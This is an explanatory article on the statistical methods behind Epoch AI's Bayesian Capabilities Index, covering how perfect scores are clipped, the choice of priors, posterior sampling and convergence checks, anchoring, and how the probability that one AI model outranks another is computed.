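A benchmark's slope affects the weight of its scores in the same way. ARC-AGI is about 2.6 times as steep as WeirdML, so if both had the same σ, a score near the middle of ARC-AGI's curve would have about seven times the weight of one near the middle of WeirdML's. The weights would be equal if ARC-AGI's σ were about 2.6 times as large as WeirdML's. Epoch AI says the index gives more weight to benchmarks that carry the most signal, and near the middle of the curve, the ratio of slope to noise determines that weight.

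### The criticism of how Epoch clips perfect scores

On 17 November 2026, thirteen days after the switch, Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, criticised the new method on the forum LessWrong. The form of the likelihood makes this sensitivity easy to understand. Its logarithm, leaving out terms that don't depend on the expected score, is:

μk × log(y) + (1 − μ)k × log(1 − y) − log Γ(μk) − log Γ((1 − μ)k)

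Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. The observed score y enters only through log(y) and log(1 − y). For a score close to 1, log(y) is almost zero whichever bound Epoch chooses, but log(1 − y) is −4.6 for a bound of 0.99, −6.9 for 0.999 and −9.2 for 0.9999. Each extra nine lowers log(1 − y) by another 2.3, without limit. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 is negligible as a test result, but it counts as substantial evidence in the likelihood.

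To find the best-fitting expected score for one perfect result, set the derivative of the formula with respect to μ to zero:

ψ(μk) − ψ((1 − μ)k) = log(y / (1 − y))

The digamma function ψ is the derivative of log Γ. With k = 24, the solution is μ = 0.974 if Epoch clips at 0.99, 0.988 if it clips at 0.999, and 0.993 if it clips at 0.9999. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, these values correspond to ECIs 36.3, 44.4 and 49.2 points above the benchmark's difficulty. Moving the bound from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 8.1 points, and moving it to 0.9999 adds another 4.8. Each further 9 in the bound adds fewer points, but the total grows without limit.

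The size of the steps depends on the benchmark's slope and noise. The steps would be about 10 and 6 points with WeirdML's slope, and about 4 and 2 with ARC-AGI's. They are larger on benchmarks with less noise. With a slope of 0.1, they would be about 12 and 6.5 points if σ were 0.05 instead of 0.1.

On a test with 50 questions, the gain from a perfect score depends heavily on the bound. With σ = 0.1 and a slope of 0.1, an AI model that improves from 48 to 49 right answers gains 4.6 ECI points on that benchmark alone. Getting the last question right adds another 3.7 points if the bound is 0.99, 11.8 if it is 0.999 and 16.6 if it is 0.9999. But a perfect score on such a short test isn't enough to tell a true success rate of 99% from one of 99.9%, since even an AI model with a 97% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 50 right more than a fifth of the time.

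The same problem exists at the bottom of the scale, where a score of zero lowers an estimate by an amount that depends on the lower bound. The formula is symmetrical, so the steps are as large as those at the top. Zeros are common when a benchmark is new and very hard, and rescaling also turns results below the guessing rate into zeros.

### How far other scores dampen the effect

An AI model's ECI never depends on one perfect score alone, because the model must also have at least four scores between 10% and 90%, which have much more weight. With a slope and noise level of 0.1, a score near 50% has an error of about 4 ECI points, so four such scores together have an error of about 2. A perfect score has an error of about 10, so it has about a twenty-fifth of the combined weight of those four.

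In the following example, an AI model scores 50% on four benchmarks with a difficulty of 150 and 100% on benchmarks with a difficulty of 110. All the benchmarks have a slope and noise level of 0.1, and the calculation treats these properties as known.

| Upper clipping bound | ECI from one perfect score alone | ECI from four scores of 50% and one perfect score | ECI from four scores of 50% and ten perfect scores |
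|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 146.3 | 149.9 | 148.9 |
| 0.999 | 154.4 | 150.2 | 151.5 |
| 0.9999 | 159.2 | 150.6 | 153.4 |

Each change of bound moves the ECI by only about 0.4 points for an AI model with one perfect score, but the two changes move it by 2.6 and 1.9 points for a model with ten. Changing the bound therefore most affects AI models with many perfect scores on old benchmarks and few results on hard ones.

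In the full fit, the bound can also affect the index indirectly, because Epoch estimates the benchmarks' properties from the same scores. Suppose an AI model has an expected score of 95% on a benchmark and gets 100%. If Epoch clips scores at 0.99, this result is about equally likely under a noise level of 0.10 and one of 0.15. If it clips at 0.999, the result is about 5 times as likely under the higher noise level, and at 0.9999 about 23 times as likely. Several such results could raise the benchmark's estimated noise, which would give all its scores less weight, including the informative ones in the middle.

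A tighter bound could also affect ECIs through the anchor models, GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it raised GPT-5's estimated capability but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, the distance between them would grow, and the ECIs of other AI models would shift. A 2% increase in that distance would lower an AI model at 174 to about 173, even if it had no perfect scores.

These effects can reinforce or offset one another, so the examples can't show how much any published ECI would change. They suggest that for most AI models the sensitivity is far smaller than the 8-point step for a single score, though it could still matter when two AI models are only a point or two apart.

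### Alternatives to clipping

Statisticians often censor measurements that fall beyond the end of a scale. With censoring, Epoch would use the probability of scoring at least 99.9% for a perfect score, instead of the density at exactly 99.9%. The next table compares the two for a benchmark with a slope and noise level of 0.1.

| ECI points above the difficulty | Expected score | Clipping: likelihood relative to its peak | Censoring: probability of at least 99.9% |
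|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 95.3% | 0.13 | 1% |
| 40 | 98.2% | 0.89 | 22% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.87 | 59% |
| 60 | 99.8% | 0.45 | 83% |
| 70 | 99.9% | 0.19 | 93% |
| 80 | 99.97% | 0.07 | 97% |

With clipping, the likelihood peaks when the AI model's capability is about 44 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and then falls. A perfect score therefore counts as evidence against a very capable AI model, which would be expected to score above 99.9%, even though no higher score is possible. With censoring, the probability keeps rising with capability, so a perfect score can only raise the estimate. The cut-off would still have some influence, since scoring at least 99% is easier than scoring at least 99.9%.

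Unlike clipping, censoring doesn't put an upper limit on an AI model's estimated capability. An AI model with only perfect scores could have almost any capability above a certain level, which accurately reflects the evidence. The index already excludes such AI models because it requires four scores between 10% and 90%.

Another option is to model the number of right answers. If an AI model answers each of n questions correctly with probability p, the probability of a perfect result is pⁿ. This approach needs no clipping, and it treats 50 right out of 50 as weaker evidence than 500 out of 500. The guessing rate can also be included in p, which would avoid negative scores.

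On its own, this binomial likelihood would far understate the variation in scores. It would imply a standard deviation of about two percentage points for scores near 50% on a 500-question benchmark, while the old fit typically missed held-out scores by about ten points. A beta-binomial likelihood solves this by first letting the success rate vary around the curve, with the same kind of noise that Epoch uses now, and then drawing the number of right answers. Epoch would need to know how many questions each benchmark has and find another solution for benchmarks that give partial credit.

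Epoch AI has already used data on individual questions to study whether AI progress has accelerated. It fitted an IRT model in which each question had its own difficulty and slope, choosing the values that minimised binary cross-entropy, a measure of how improbable the observed right and wrong answers are, plus a penalty on extreme values. This calculation uses the right and wrong answers directly, so nothing has to be clipped. But it requires a record of every answer, and developers usually publish only an overall percentage.

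A smaller change would be to match the bound to the length of the test, for example by counting a perfect result as half a question short of full marks. A perfect result would then count as 0.99 on a 50-question test and 0.999 on a 500-question test. Epoch could also keep its current likelihood, refit the index with bounds of 0.99 and 0.9999, and publish how much each AI model's ECI changes.

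## Priors, constraints and the sampling procedure

To turn the likelihood into a posterior, Epoch needs a prior for every capability, difficulty, slope and noise level. It also needs a way to fix the scale and a procedure that can draw plausible values for hundreds of parameters at once.

### Why the scores can't fix the scale

The expected scores don't change if all the capabilities and difficulties shift by the same amount, or if they stretch and the slopes shrink in proportion, so more benchmark data wouldn't determine the scale. *OpenGameEval* (2026), which fits a similar curve to AI agents' results on programming tasks in a game engine, describes the same problem.

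In a Bayesian fit, an unfixed scale also makes sampling less efficient. One posterior draw might put all the capabilities near 0 and another might put them all near 30, with the same differences between AI models. The sampler would spend much of its time moving between these equivalent solutions.

Epoch AI removes both freedoms by requiring the benchmarks' difficulties to sum to 0 and their slopes to multiply to 1, so the slopes' geometric mean is also 1. The example below has three benchmarks and one AI model. At the start, the difficulties average 1.5 and the slopes have a geometric mean of 2.

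| | Difficulties of A, B and C | Slopes of A, B and C | AI model's capability | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the constraints | 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 2, 4 | 1.75 | 68%, 62%, 27% |
| After subtracting 1.5 from capability and difficulties | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.25 | 68%, 62%, 27% |
| After also doubling them and halving the slopes | −1, 0, 1 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 68%, 62%, 27% |

The last row satisfies both constraints. Any further shift would make the sum of the difficulties differ from zero, and any further stretch would make the product of the slopes differ from one.

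If every capability, difficulty and slope changed sign, the expected scores would stay the same, so the reversed scale would fit the data equally well. But the weakest AI model would then have the highest capability. Epoch's prior rules this out by allowing only positive slopes.

Ho and colleagues fixed the scale with WinoGrande alone, so any uncertainty about that benchmark carried over to every other value. Averages over all the benchmarks depend much less on any one of them. The constraints affect only the raw scale on which Epoch fits the statistical model. Epoch then converts each posterior draw to the ECI scale, with the anchor models at 130 and 150, so a new benchmark that changes the average difficulty doesn't change any ECI just by moving the raw scale's zero.

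### What each prior allows

The raw scale is constructed so that a typical slope is 1. On the ECI scale, the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. If a typical slope on the ECI scale is about 0.1, one raw unit equals about ten ECI points. The examples below use that conversion.

| Parameter | Prior | Range with 90% of the prior probability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability of each AI model | Uniform(−50, 50) | −45 to 45 |
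| Difficulty of each benchmark | Uniform(−50, 50) | about −45 to 45 |
| Slope of each benchmark | LogNormal(0, τ_α) | 0.44 to 2.28 if τ_α is 0.5 |
| Noise of each benchmark | LogNormal(ln σ_median, τ_σ), below 0.5 | 0.04 to 0.23 if σ_median is 0.1 and τ_σ is 0.5 |
| τ_α, the spread of the slopes | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) | 0.22 to 1.14 |
| σ_median, the typical noise | LogNormal(ln 0.1, 0.5) | 0.04 to 0.23 |
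| τ_σ, the spread of the noise levels | LogNormal(ln 0.5, 0.5) | 0.22 to 1.14 |

Uniform(−50, 50) gives the same probability to every value between −50 and 50 and rules out everything else. That range covers about 1,000 ECI points, while Epoch's published estimates run only from about 50 to 174, so the limits should rarely matter.

If a parameter has a LogNormal(m, s) prior, its logarithm follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The prior for the typical noise level is LogNormal(ln 0.1, 0.5), so its median is 0.1. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, which here is 0.822 on either side of ln 0.1. Since exp(0.822) is 2.28, the 90% range for the noise level runs from 0.1/2.28 = 0.044 to 0.1 × 2.28 = 0.228.

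Before seeing any data, Epoch expects scores near the middle of a typical benchmark's curve to have a standard deviation of 4 to 23 percentage points. Chance alone would produce about the lower figure on a test with 130 questions and the upper figure on a test with five. The median of ten points is close to the typical error Ho and colleagues found when they predicted held-out scores with the old method.

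The slope prior, LogNormal(0, τ_α), has a median of 1 and is symmetric on a log scale, so a slope is as likely to be above 2 as below 1/2. The parameter τ_α controls how much slopes vary across benchmarks. If it is 0.5, there is about a one in six chance that the slopes of two randomly chosen benchmarks differ by at least a factor of 2.6, the ratio between the slopes of ARC-AGI and WeirdML.

Epoch gives τ_α its own prior, called a hyperprior, and estimates it together with everything else. At 0.22, the low end of the 90% range, benchmarks would have similar slopes, mostly between 0.70 and 1.44. At 1.14, the high end, most slopes would lie between 0.15 and 6.5. The other two hyperpriors are for σ_median, which sets the typical noise level, and τ_σ, which controls how much benchmarks differ from that level. Together they imply a 90% probability that any one benchmark's noise is between roughly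 0.03 and 0.3.

Epoch calls these hyperpriors weakly informative. In *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of how well AI grades short written answers, such priors pull extreme estimates towards plausible values but let the data dominate when evidence is plentiful. With several dozen benchmarks, the data should largely determine the typical noise level and the spread of the slopes.

### How benchmarks with few results borrow from the others

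A new benchmark may have results for only a handful of AI models. Its slope is then hard to estimate, because one lucky score can make the curve look much steeper than it is. A hierarchical prior pulls each slope towards the typical one, and pulls harder when the benchmark has less data. This effect, called partial pooling or shrinkage, is a compromise between estimating each slope separately, which would produce some extreme values, and forcing all the slopes to be equal, which would ignore real differences.

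Suppose a benchmark's own results suggest a slope of 3, three times the typical value. The table shows the pooled estimate for different amounts of evidence. These estimates assume a bell-shaped error in the logarithm of the slope and leave out the constraint on the product of the slopes.

| Standard error of the log slope from the benchmark's own results | Estimate if τ_α is 0.22 | Estimate if τ_α is 0.5 | Estimate if τ_α is 1.14 |
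|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (few results) | 1.14 | 1.57 | 2.36 |
| 0.3 | 1.47 | 2.24 | 2.79 |
| 0.1 (many results) | 2.49 | 2.88 | 2.97 |

The middle column comes from a weighted average of log slopes. With few results, the benchmark's own estimate gets a weight of 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.6²), or 0.41, and the typical log slope of 0 gets the rest. The pooled log slope is therefore 0.41 × ln 3, or 0.45, which corresponds to a slope of 1.57.

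Changing a benchmark's slope also affects the capability estimates of the AI models that took it. The weight of a mid-range score grows with the square of the slope, so reducing the slope from 3 to 1.57 cuts that weight by almost three-quarters. The same reduction means that an expected score of 90% puts an AI model about 14 ECI points above the benchmark's difficulty instead of about 7. Pooling makes it harder for a sparsely tested benchmark to dominate the index, but if the benchmark really is unusually steep, the estimates will be wrong until more results come in.

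*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), which presents a framework developed at the UK AI Security Institute, uses pooling more extensively than Epoch's index does. It recommends hierarchical Bayesian models for AI evaluations in general, including those with fewer than 20 data points. The framework groups repeated attempts within questions, questions within subdomains and subdomains within domains, and shares information at every level. For example, a low score on one reasoning benchmark lowers the estimate for another. Epoch's index uses all benchmarks, whether they test reasoning or coding, to estimate the same capability, and its hierarchy covers only slopes and noise levels.

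HiBayES also works with the result on each question, so using it for the index would leave out the many AI models that have only overall scores.

### What flat priors mean for AI models with little data

Epoch gives each AI model the same flat prior and doesn't pool capabilities, so an AI model's estimate isn't pulled towards the average of the others. Luettgau and colleagues warn that statistical models without pooling tend to exaggerate differences and produce overconfident conclusions. Epoch's ranking of AI models is susceptible to this. If ten equally capable AI models each had a standard error of 3 ECI points, the highest estimate would be 4.6 points too high on average, and a flat prior wouldn't correct it.

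However, pooling capabilities would lower the estimates for the most capable new AI models, because they are far above average and have few results. The next table compares a flat prior with a bell-shaped one centered on an ECI of 140, with a standard deviation of 15. In both rows, an AI model has four scores of 50% that suggest an ECI of 170. The calculation treats the benchmarks' properties as known.

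| Benchmarks behind the four scores | ECI and 90% interval with a flat prior | ECI and 90% interval with the bell-shaped prior |
|---|---|---|
| Slope 0.1, noise 0.1 | 170 (167 to 173) | 169 (166 to 173) |
| Slope 0.05, noise 0.2 | 170 (157 to 183) | 163 (152 to 175) |

The choice of prior has little effect on the estimate if the benchmarks are reasonably steep and precise. On noisy benchmarks with gentle slopes, it moves the estimate by almost seven points, or nearly six months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The AI models in both cases meet Epoch's requirement of four scores between 10% and 90%. This requirement excludes AI models with almost no useful evidence, but the prior can still matter for the rest.

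A flat prior on capability can imply strong assumptions about scores. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, a capability drawn from Uniform(−50, 50) gives an expected score below 1% or above 99% in 91% of cases. Nobody believes real AI models score at the extremes that often. The prior does little harm, though, because a few mid-range scores confine a model's capability to a narrow range where the prior is constant.

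The prior is also the same regardless of an AI model's release date, developer or training compute, which Epoch doesn't use. This makes the index more useful for studying progress. If Epoch assumed that newer AI models were more capable, any upward trend in the results would partly reflect that assumption.

But some of the omitted information is useful. *OpenGameEval* found that AI models from the same developer resembled each other far more than those from different developers. Even when it estimated abilities without using information about who made each AI model, differences between the four developers' families accounted for 76% of the variation. That result comes from 13 AI models and one kind of task, so the share could be quite different across the whole index.

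Suppose past releases suggest that a new AI model's ECI will be five points above its predecessor's, with a standard deviation of five, and an estimate from the model's own scores has an error of eight points. Combining the two would reduce the error to 4.2 points. But the combined estimate would be worse for releases that broke with the past, such as unusually large advances, which readers most want the index to detect.

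### How Epoch draws from the posterior

The new method estimates one capability for each AI model, three parameters for each benchmark and three hyperparameters, and the two constraints reduce the number of unknowns by two. For the launch-era data on 147 AI models and 39 benchmarks, it would have had 265 unknowns. Trying just five values for each, as in the earlier single-parameter example, would require about 10¹⁸⁵ combinations. Epoch instead samples from the posterior, which draws combinations in proportion to their probability.

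Epoch wrote the statistical model in PyMC, a Python package, and samples from it with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS). NUTS treats the current set of parameter values as a ball on a landscape where more probable values lie lower. It pushes the ball in a random direction and follows its path in small steps, stopping when the path starts to turn back on itself to avoid covering the same region again. It then picks a point along the path as the next draw.

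A target acceptance rate of 0.95 makes the sampler take fairly short, accurate steps, and a maximum tree depth of 10 limits each path to about 1,000 steps. Epoch runs four separate sequences of draws, called chains, to check whether they agree.

Capabilities, difficulties and slopes are strongly correlated in the posterior, which slows the sampler. If a benchmark is harder than it seemed, the AI models that did well on it must be more capable. When only a few AI models have taken both old and new benchmarks, the old models and benchmarks can also shift up or down together relative to the new ones with little effect on the fit. The constraints don't prevent this, because they fix only the average difficulty and slope.

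When parameters are correlated, the posterior has a long, narrow ridge. The sampler has to travel the ridge's whole length in steps short enough for its width. For two parameters with a correlation of 0.9, the ridge is about 4 times as long as it is wide, and for a correlation of 0.99, about 14 times.

NUTS adapts to the shape of the posterior through a mass matrix, which sets how far it moves in each direction. PyMC's default is a diagonal matrix, which scales each parameter separately. It can correct for one parameter having a wider range than another, but not for the narrow diagonal ridge that forms when two parameters are strongly correlated. With this default, Epoch needed about 12,000 draws per chain. A dense mass matrix also accounts for correlations between parameters, so it can make the ridge rounder.

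For 265 parameters, a dense matrix has about 35,000 distinct entries, so Epoch estimates it from a preliminary run:

1. A pilot run with the diagonal matrix takes 1,000 tuning steps and 1,000 draws per chain.
2. Epoch calculates the correlations between parameters from the pilot draws and builds the dense matrix.
3. The main run takes 500 tuning steps, which adjust the sampler and don't count as results, followed by 1,000 draws per chain.

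The four chains of the main run give 4,000 posterior draws. Including the pilot and tuning, the procedure takes 3,500 steps per chain, less than a third of the 12,000 draws needed before. The dense mass matrix requires extra arithmetic, which offsets some of that gain. The mass matrix affects only how efficiently the sampler explores the posterior, so errors in the correlations estimated from the pilot slow the main run but don't change the distribution it samples from.

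### The convergence checks and their limits

Epoch accepts a fit only if it has no divergences, a bulk effective sample size of at least 400 for every parameter and an R-hat of at most 1.01.

A divergence occurs when the simulated path departs sharply from the one the ball should follow, usually because the landscape curves too abruptly for the step size. The draws may then underrepresent the sharply curved region. Hierarchical priors often cause this problem, and *Funneling*, a post with worked examples, says it is worst when data are scarce. The slopes must all lie close to 1 when τ_α is small, but they can spread out when it is large. The plausible region is therefore shaped like a funnel, and a step size that suits the wide part is too large for the neck.

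Successive draws tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample size is used to express how many independent draws would be as informative as the actual ones. With an effective sample size of 400, the random error in a parameter's mean is 1/√400, or 5%, of its posterior standard deviation. For an AI model whose ECI has a standard deviation of 2 points, that is about 0.1 points.

This "bulk" check covers the middle of the distribution, but the ends of a 90% interval depend on the tails. *OpenGameEval* and *Autoscoring Anticlimax* checked the tails as well as the bulk, while Epoch's published standards don't mention a tail check. The practical risk is small. For the same AI model, the 5th percentile would have an error of about 0.2 points if the effective sample size in the tail were 400, and about 0.4 points if it were 100.

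R-hat compares the variation across all the chains with the variation within each chain. It is close to 1 if the chains have settled on the same distribution. Under the basic formula, an R-hat of 1.01 for an ECI with a standard deviation of 2 points means the averages of the four chains differ by about 0.3 points.

These standards are fairly strict. Epoch would have rejected the fit in *OpenGameEval* because it had five divergences, even though its minimum effective sample size was 1,237 and its highest R-hat was 1.010. If Epoch's main run fails a check, Epoch reruns it with more draws, up to 16,000 per chain. As a last resort, Epoch goes back to the diagonal matrix, with up to 32,000 draws per chain.

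If the draws pass the checks, they probably represent the posterior well. The checks can still miss a separate group of plausible values if no chain reaches it. They can expose such a group when chains settle in different places, as happened in a version of the index with four skills.

These checks can't show whether the statistical model is right. For example, fits with clipping bounds of 0.99 and 0.999 could both pass every check and still give different ECIs, so the checks can't settle Tim H's criticism of the bound. They also can't show whether the priors are right or whether one number can describe an AI model's capability.

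Testing those choices requires other methods. Epoch could refit the index with different priors, or hide some scores and check how often they fall within the predicted range. Luettgau and colleagues recommend fitting several statistical models to the same data and comparing how well each should predict new results. For the index, this comparison could show whether benchmarks need separate noise levels, or whether sharing information between AI models from the same developer improves predictions.

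## From sampled values to scores, intervals and model comparisons

Each of the 4,000 posterior draws contains a raw capability for every AI model. Epoch calculates the published scores and intervals from these draws. The draws can also be used to calculate the probability that one AI model is more capable than another.

### From raw capabilities to published scores

Epoch AI applies the conversion from raw capability C to ECI, which the old method also used, to each draw separately:

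ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

All the capabilities in the formula come from the same draw. The table applies the formula to three invented draws and three invented AI models, A, B and M.

| Invented draw | Sonnet, raw | GPT-5, raw | M, raw | A, raw | B, raw | ECI of M | ECI of A | ECI of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 140 | 170.0 | 168.0 |
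| 2 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 140 | 172.2 | 173.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 140 | 166.4 | 164.5 |

In draw 1, A is 4.0 raw units above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the anchor models are 2.0 units apart, so A's ECI is 130 + 20 × 4.0/2.0, or 170. Over the three draws, A's ECI averages 169.5 and B's averages 168.6. If these were the only draws, Epoch would publish those two averages.

Three draws are too few for a 90% interval and give only a crude range for A, from 166.4 to 172.2. With 4,000 draws, Epoch can sort A's values and read off the 5th percentile, which has 200 draws below it, and the 95th, which has 200 above it.

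Averaging the raw capabilities before converting them would put A at 169.3. The results differ because the formula divides by the distance between the anchors, and a short distance raises A's ECI by more than an equally unusual long one lowers it. The difference is small here but would grow if the anchors' capabilities varied more between draws.

A published mean can be closer to one end of its interval than the other. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, which came from the old bootstrap, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had an ECI of 143.8 and a range from 140.5 to 157.8. In a posterior with that shape, a minority of very high draws would pull the mean up, so more than half of the draws would probably be below the published score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's rebuild of the index, gives highest-density intervals for its single-number version.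 These are the narrowest ranges that contain 90% of the probability, so they cut off more of a long tail than Epoch's percentiles do.

### How the anchors affect other intervals

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the top of the fraction is always zero, so its ECI is 130 in every draw. For GPT-5, the top and bottom are equal, so its ECI is always 150. The evidence about these two models is still imperfect, and the conversion moves the resulting uncertainty into the other models' intervals. In the invented draws, A has a raw capability of 4.9 in both draw 2 and draw 3, but its ECI falls from 172.2 in draw 2 to 166.4 in draw 3 because the anchors are farther apart in draw 3. M stays at 140 because it is halfway between the anchors in every draw.

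Errors in GPT-5's estimated capability most affect the scores of AI models far above 150. If new results raised that estimate by two points and changed nothing else, the distance between the anchors would grow from 20 to 22 of the old points, and an AI model at 174 would fall to 130 + 20 × 44/22, or 170.

For small errors, the following approximation holds:

error in ECI ≈ own error − (1 − r) × Sonnet's error − r × GPT-5's error

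Here r is (ECI − 130)/20, and the errors on the right are errors in the raw capabilities, converted to ECI points. The next table assumes that the three errors are independent and each have a standard deviation of one point.

| ECI of the AI model | Effect of rating Sonnet one point too high | Effect of rating GPT-5 one point too high | Standard deviation of the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | −2.0 | +1.0 | 2.4 |
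| 140 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.2 |
| 150 | 0 | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| 160 | +0.5 | −1.5 | 1.9 |
| 174 | +1.2 | −2.2 | 2.7 |

If the posterior is bell-shaped, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard deviations wide. At an ECI of 174, the interval is 8.9 points wide, compared with 3.3 points if the anchors' raw capabilities were known exactly. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because an AI model tested on many of the same benchmarks as GPT-5 will share some of GPT-5's error, and the shared part partly cancels.

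The old ranges, which had the same fixed anchors, widened above 150. In Epoch AI's September data, the range was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1 at 149.6, 3.7 points for GPT-5.4 at 156.5 and 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. If errors were equal and independent, anchoring alone would make Fable 5's range about 1.4 times as wide as GPT-5.1's. The actual ratio was 2.8, so anchoring probably isn't the only cause. Another likely cause is saturation, which makes high scores less informative.

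The lower anchor seems to have affected ranges too. In September, Llama 3.1-405B and three versions of GPT-4o all had ECIs of about 129, with ranges that extended between four and five points below the estimate but less than two points above it. This would happen if Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked considerably stronger in some bootstrap refits, because holding it at 130 would then push down the scores of all the models close to it.

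Epoch AI says it may revisit the anchors as it adds new AI models and benchmarks. If it anchored the scale to two AI models that now have ECIs of 150 and 170, keeping them at those values, the interval at 174 would shrink from 8.9 points to 5.2 and the interval at 110 would grow from 8.1 points to 12.3, under the assumptions of the table. The benchmark evidence would be the same, so the width of an interval partly reflects where Epoch has put the anchors.

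Readers can compare an AI model with an anchor using only that model's interval. The anchor GPT-5 scores exactly 150 in every draw, so an AI model whose 90% interval lies entirely above 150 has more than a 95% probability of being more capable than GPT-5. To compare two AI models when neither is an anchor, readers also need to know how the two models' scores vary together across draws.

### Comparing two AI models by counting draws

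The usual way to compare A with B is to count the draws in which A has the higher capability:

probability that A is more capable than B = draws in which A is higher / all draws

A is ahead in invented draws 1 and 3, which gives two out of three, or 67%. Counting raw capabilities or ECI values gives the same answer, because within a draw:

ECI of A − ECI of B = 20 × (C of A − C of B) / (C of GPT-5 − C of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

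The denominator is positive as long as GPT-5 is more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that draw, so the conversion can't change which of A and B is ahead. If GPT-5 came out below Sonnet, the ECI scale would reverse the order of every pair, but this should practically never happen. Even if the 20-point distance between the anchors had a standard deviation of three points, zero would be 6.7 standard deviations below the mean. The choice of anchors therefore affects the intervals of A and B but not the probability that one is more capable than the other.

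In Epoch's newsletter, Bogaart and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a 72% probability of being ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, or odds of about 2.6 to 1 and 99 to 1. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 0.58 standard deviations of the difference and Fable 5.1 by 2.33.

Opus 5.5 is above Astra in 28% of the draws, and Astra is above Fable 5.1 in 99%, so Opus 5.5 must be above Fable 5.1 in at least 27%. The share could be as high as 100%, and readers can't narrow that range from these two figures alone. Epoch can calculate the exact share from the same draws.

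Pairwise probabilities also understate how hard it is to identify the single best AI model. Suppose an AI model has a 90% probability of being more capable than each of ten equally good rivals. If all the errors are independent and equally large, it has only about a 60% probability of being the most capable of the eleven.

The AI model with the higher published ECI isn't always more likely to be the more capable one. Suppose that in five draws, B is at 170 every time, while A is at 169 in four and 179 in the fifth. A has the higher mean, 171, but B is more capable in 80% of the draws. This can happen only when the posterior is lopsided and the means are close, so it is most likely among AI models with few informative scores.

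*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* also uses the draws to estimate the trend at the frontier, taking the record-holder separately in each draw. In the three invented draws, the higher of A's and B's scores is 170.0, 173.3 and 166.4, for an average of 169.9. This average is higher than either AI model's mean because whichever model is ahead in a draw sets the record. The rebuild also uses the draws to compare AI models with groups of people, such as experts in a field. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, it puts the probability that AI models have passed each group at 85% to 95%.

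### Why overlapping intervals mislead

Suppose AI model A has a mean of 173 and AI model B a mean of 170, both with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the posteriors are bell-shaped, A's 90% interval runs from 169.7 to 176.3 and B's from 166.7 to 173.3. The intervals overlap by 3.6 points and each contains the other AI model's mean, so a reader could easily conclude that the two are indistinguishable.

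The probability that A is more capable depends on the standard deviation of the difference:

standard deviation of the difference = √(s_A² + s_B² − 2 × ρ × s_A × s_B)

Here s_A and s_B are the two standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and the standard deviation of the difference is √8, or 2.83 points. A's lead of 3 points is then 1.06 standard deviations, which gives an 86% probability that A is more capable. If ρ is 0.8, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.26 points and the probability rises to 99%, although the intervals of A and B are the same in both cases.

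| A's lead in ECI points | Errors independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 69% | 79% |
| 3 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% |

A correlation of 0.8 is plausible for the ECIs of two AI models far above the anchors. If the estimate of GPT-5's raw capability is too high, the ECIs of both A and B will be too low. With equal, independent raw errors for A, B and the two anchors, anchoring alone would produce a correlation of 0.84 between the ECIs of an AI model at 173 and one at 170. Shared benchmarks can add to this correlation.

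Treating a difference as real only when the 90% intervals don't overlap is therefore a very strict test. If two AI models' scores are equally uncertain and their errors are independent, the intervals stop overlapping when the probability that the higher-scoring model is more capable reaches 99%. If the errors are positively correlated, that probability is even higher at that point.

Correlated errors may also help explain Epoch's 99% figure. Before the change, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. If both scores had a standard deviation of about 2 points, as the September range for Fable 5 suggests, and their errors were independent, a two-point lead would be only 77% likely to be real. A 99% probability would require a correlation of about 0.9 or a larger lead. Astra's score had risen to 169 by 11 November, so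 its lead may well have grown.

### How precise a probability such as 72% is

Since the probability is a share of a limited number of draws, it has a sampling error, much like the result of an opinion poll. For a probability p and n effectively independent draws, the standard error is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With 4,000 independent draws, the standard error of a 72% probability is 0.7 percentage points. With 400, the minimum effective sample size that Epoch accepts for each parameter, the standard error is 2.2 points, so repeated runs of that size would mostly give results between 68% and 76%. Epoch would need about 8,000 effective draws to reduce the standard error to half a point.

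Probabilities near 100% have smaller standard errors, but they depend on the very few draws in which the other model is ahead. If Astra has a 99% probability of being ahead of Fable 5.1, Fable 5.1 would be ahead in about 40 of 4,000 independent draws, or four of 400. Four draws are too few to distinguish reliably between 99% and 99.5%.

Epoch's minimum effective sample size of 400 applies to individual parameters, and a comparison between two AI models has its own effective sample size. For two recent models, that number may well be larger, because the sampler is slow to explore shifts that move all recent models up or down together, and those shifts barely change the difference between two of them. Calculating it directly from the sequence of wins and losses across the draws would show whether it is larger.

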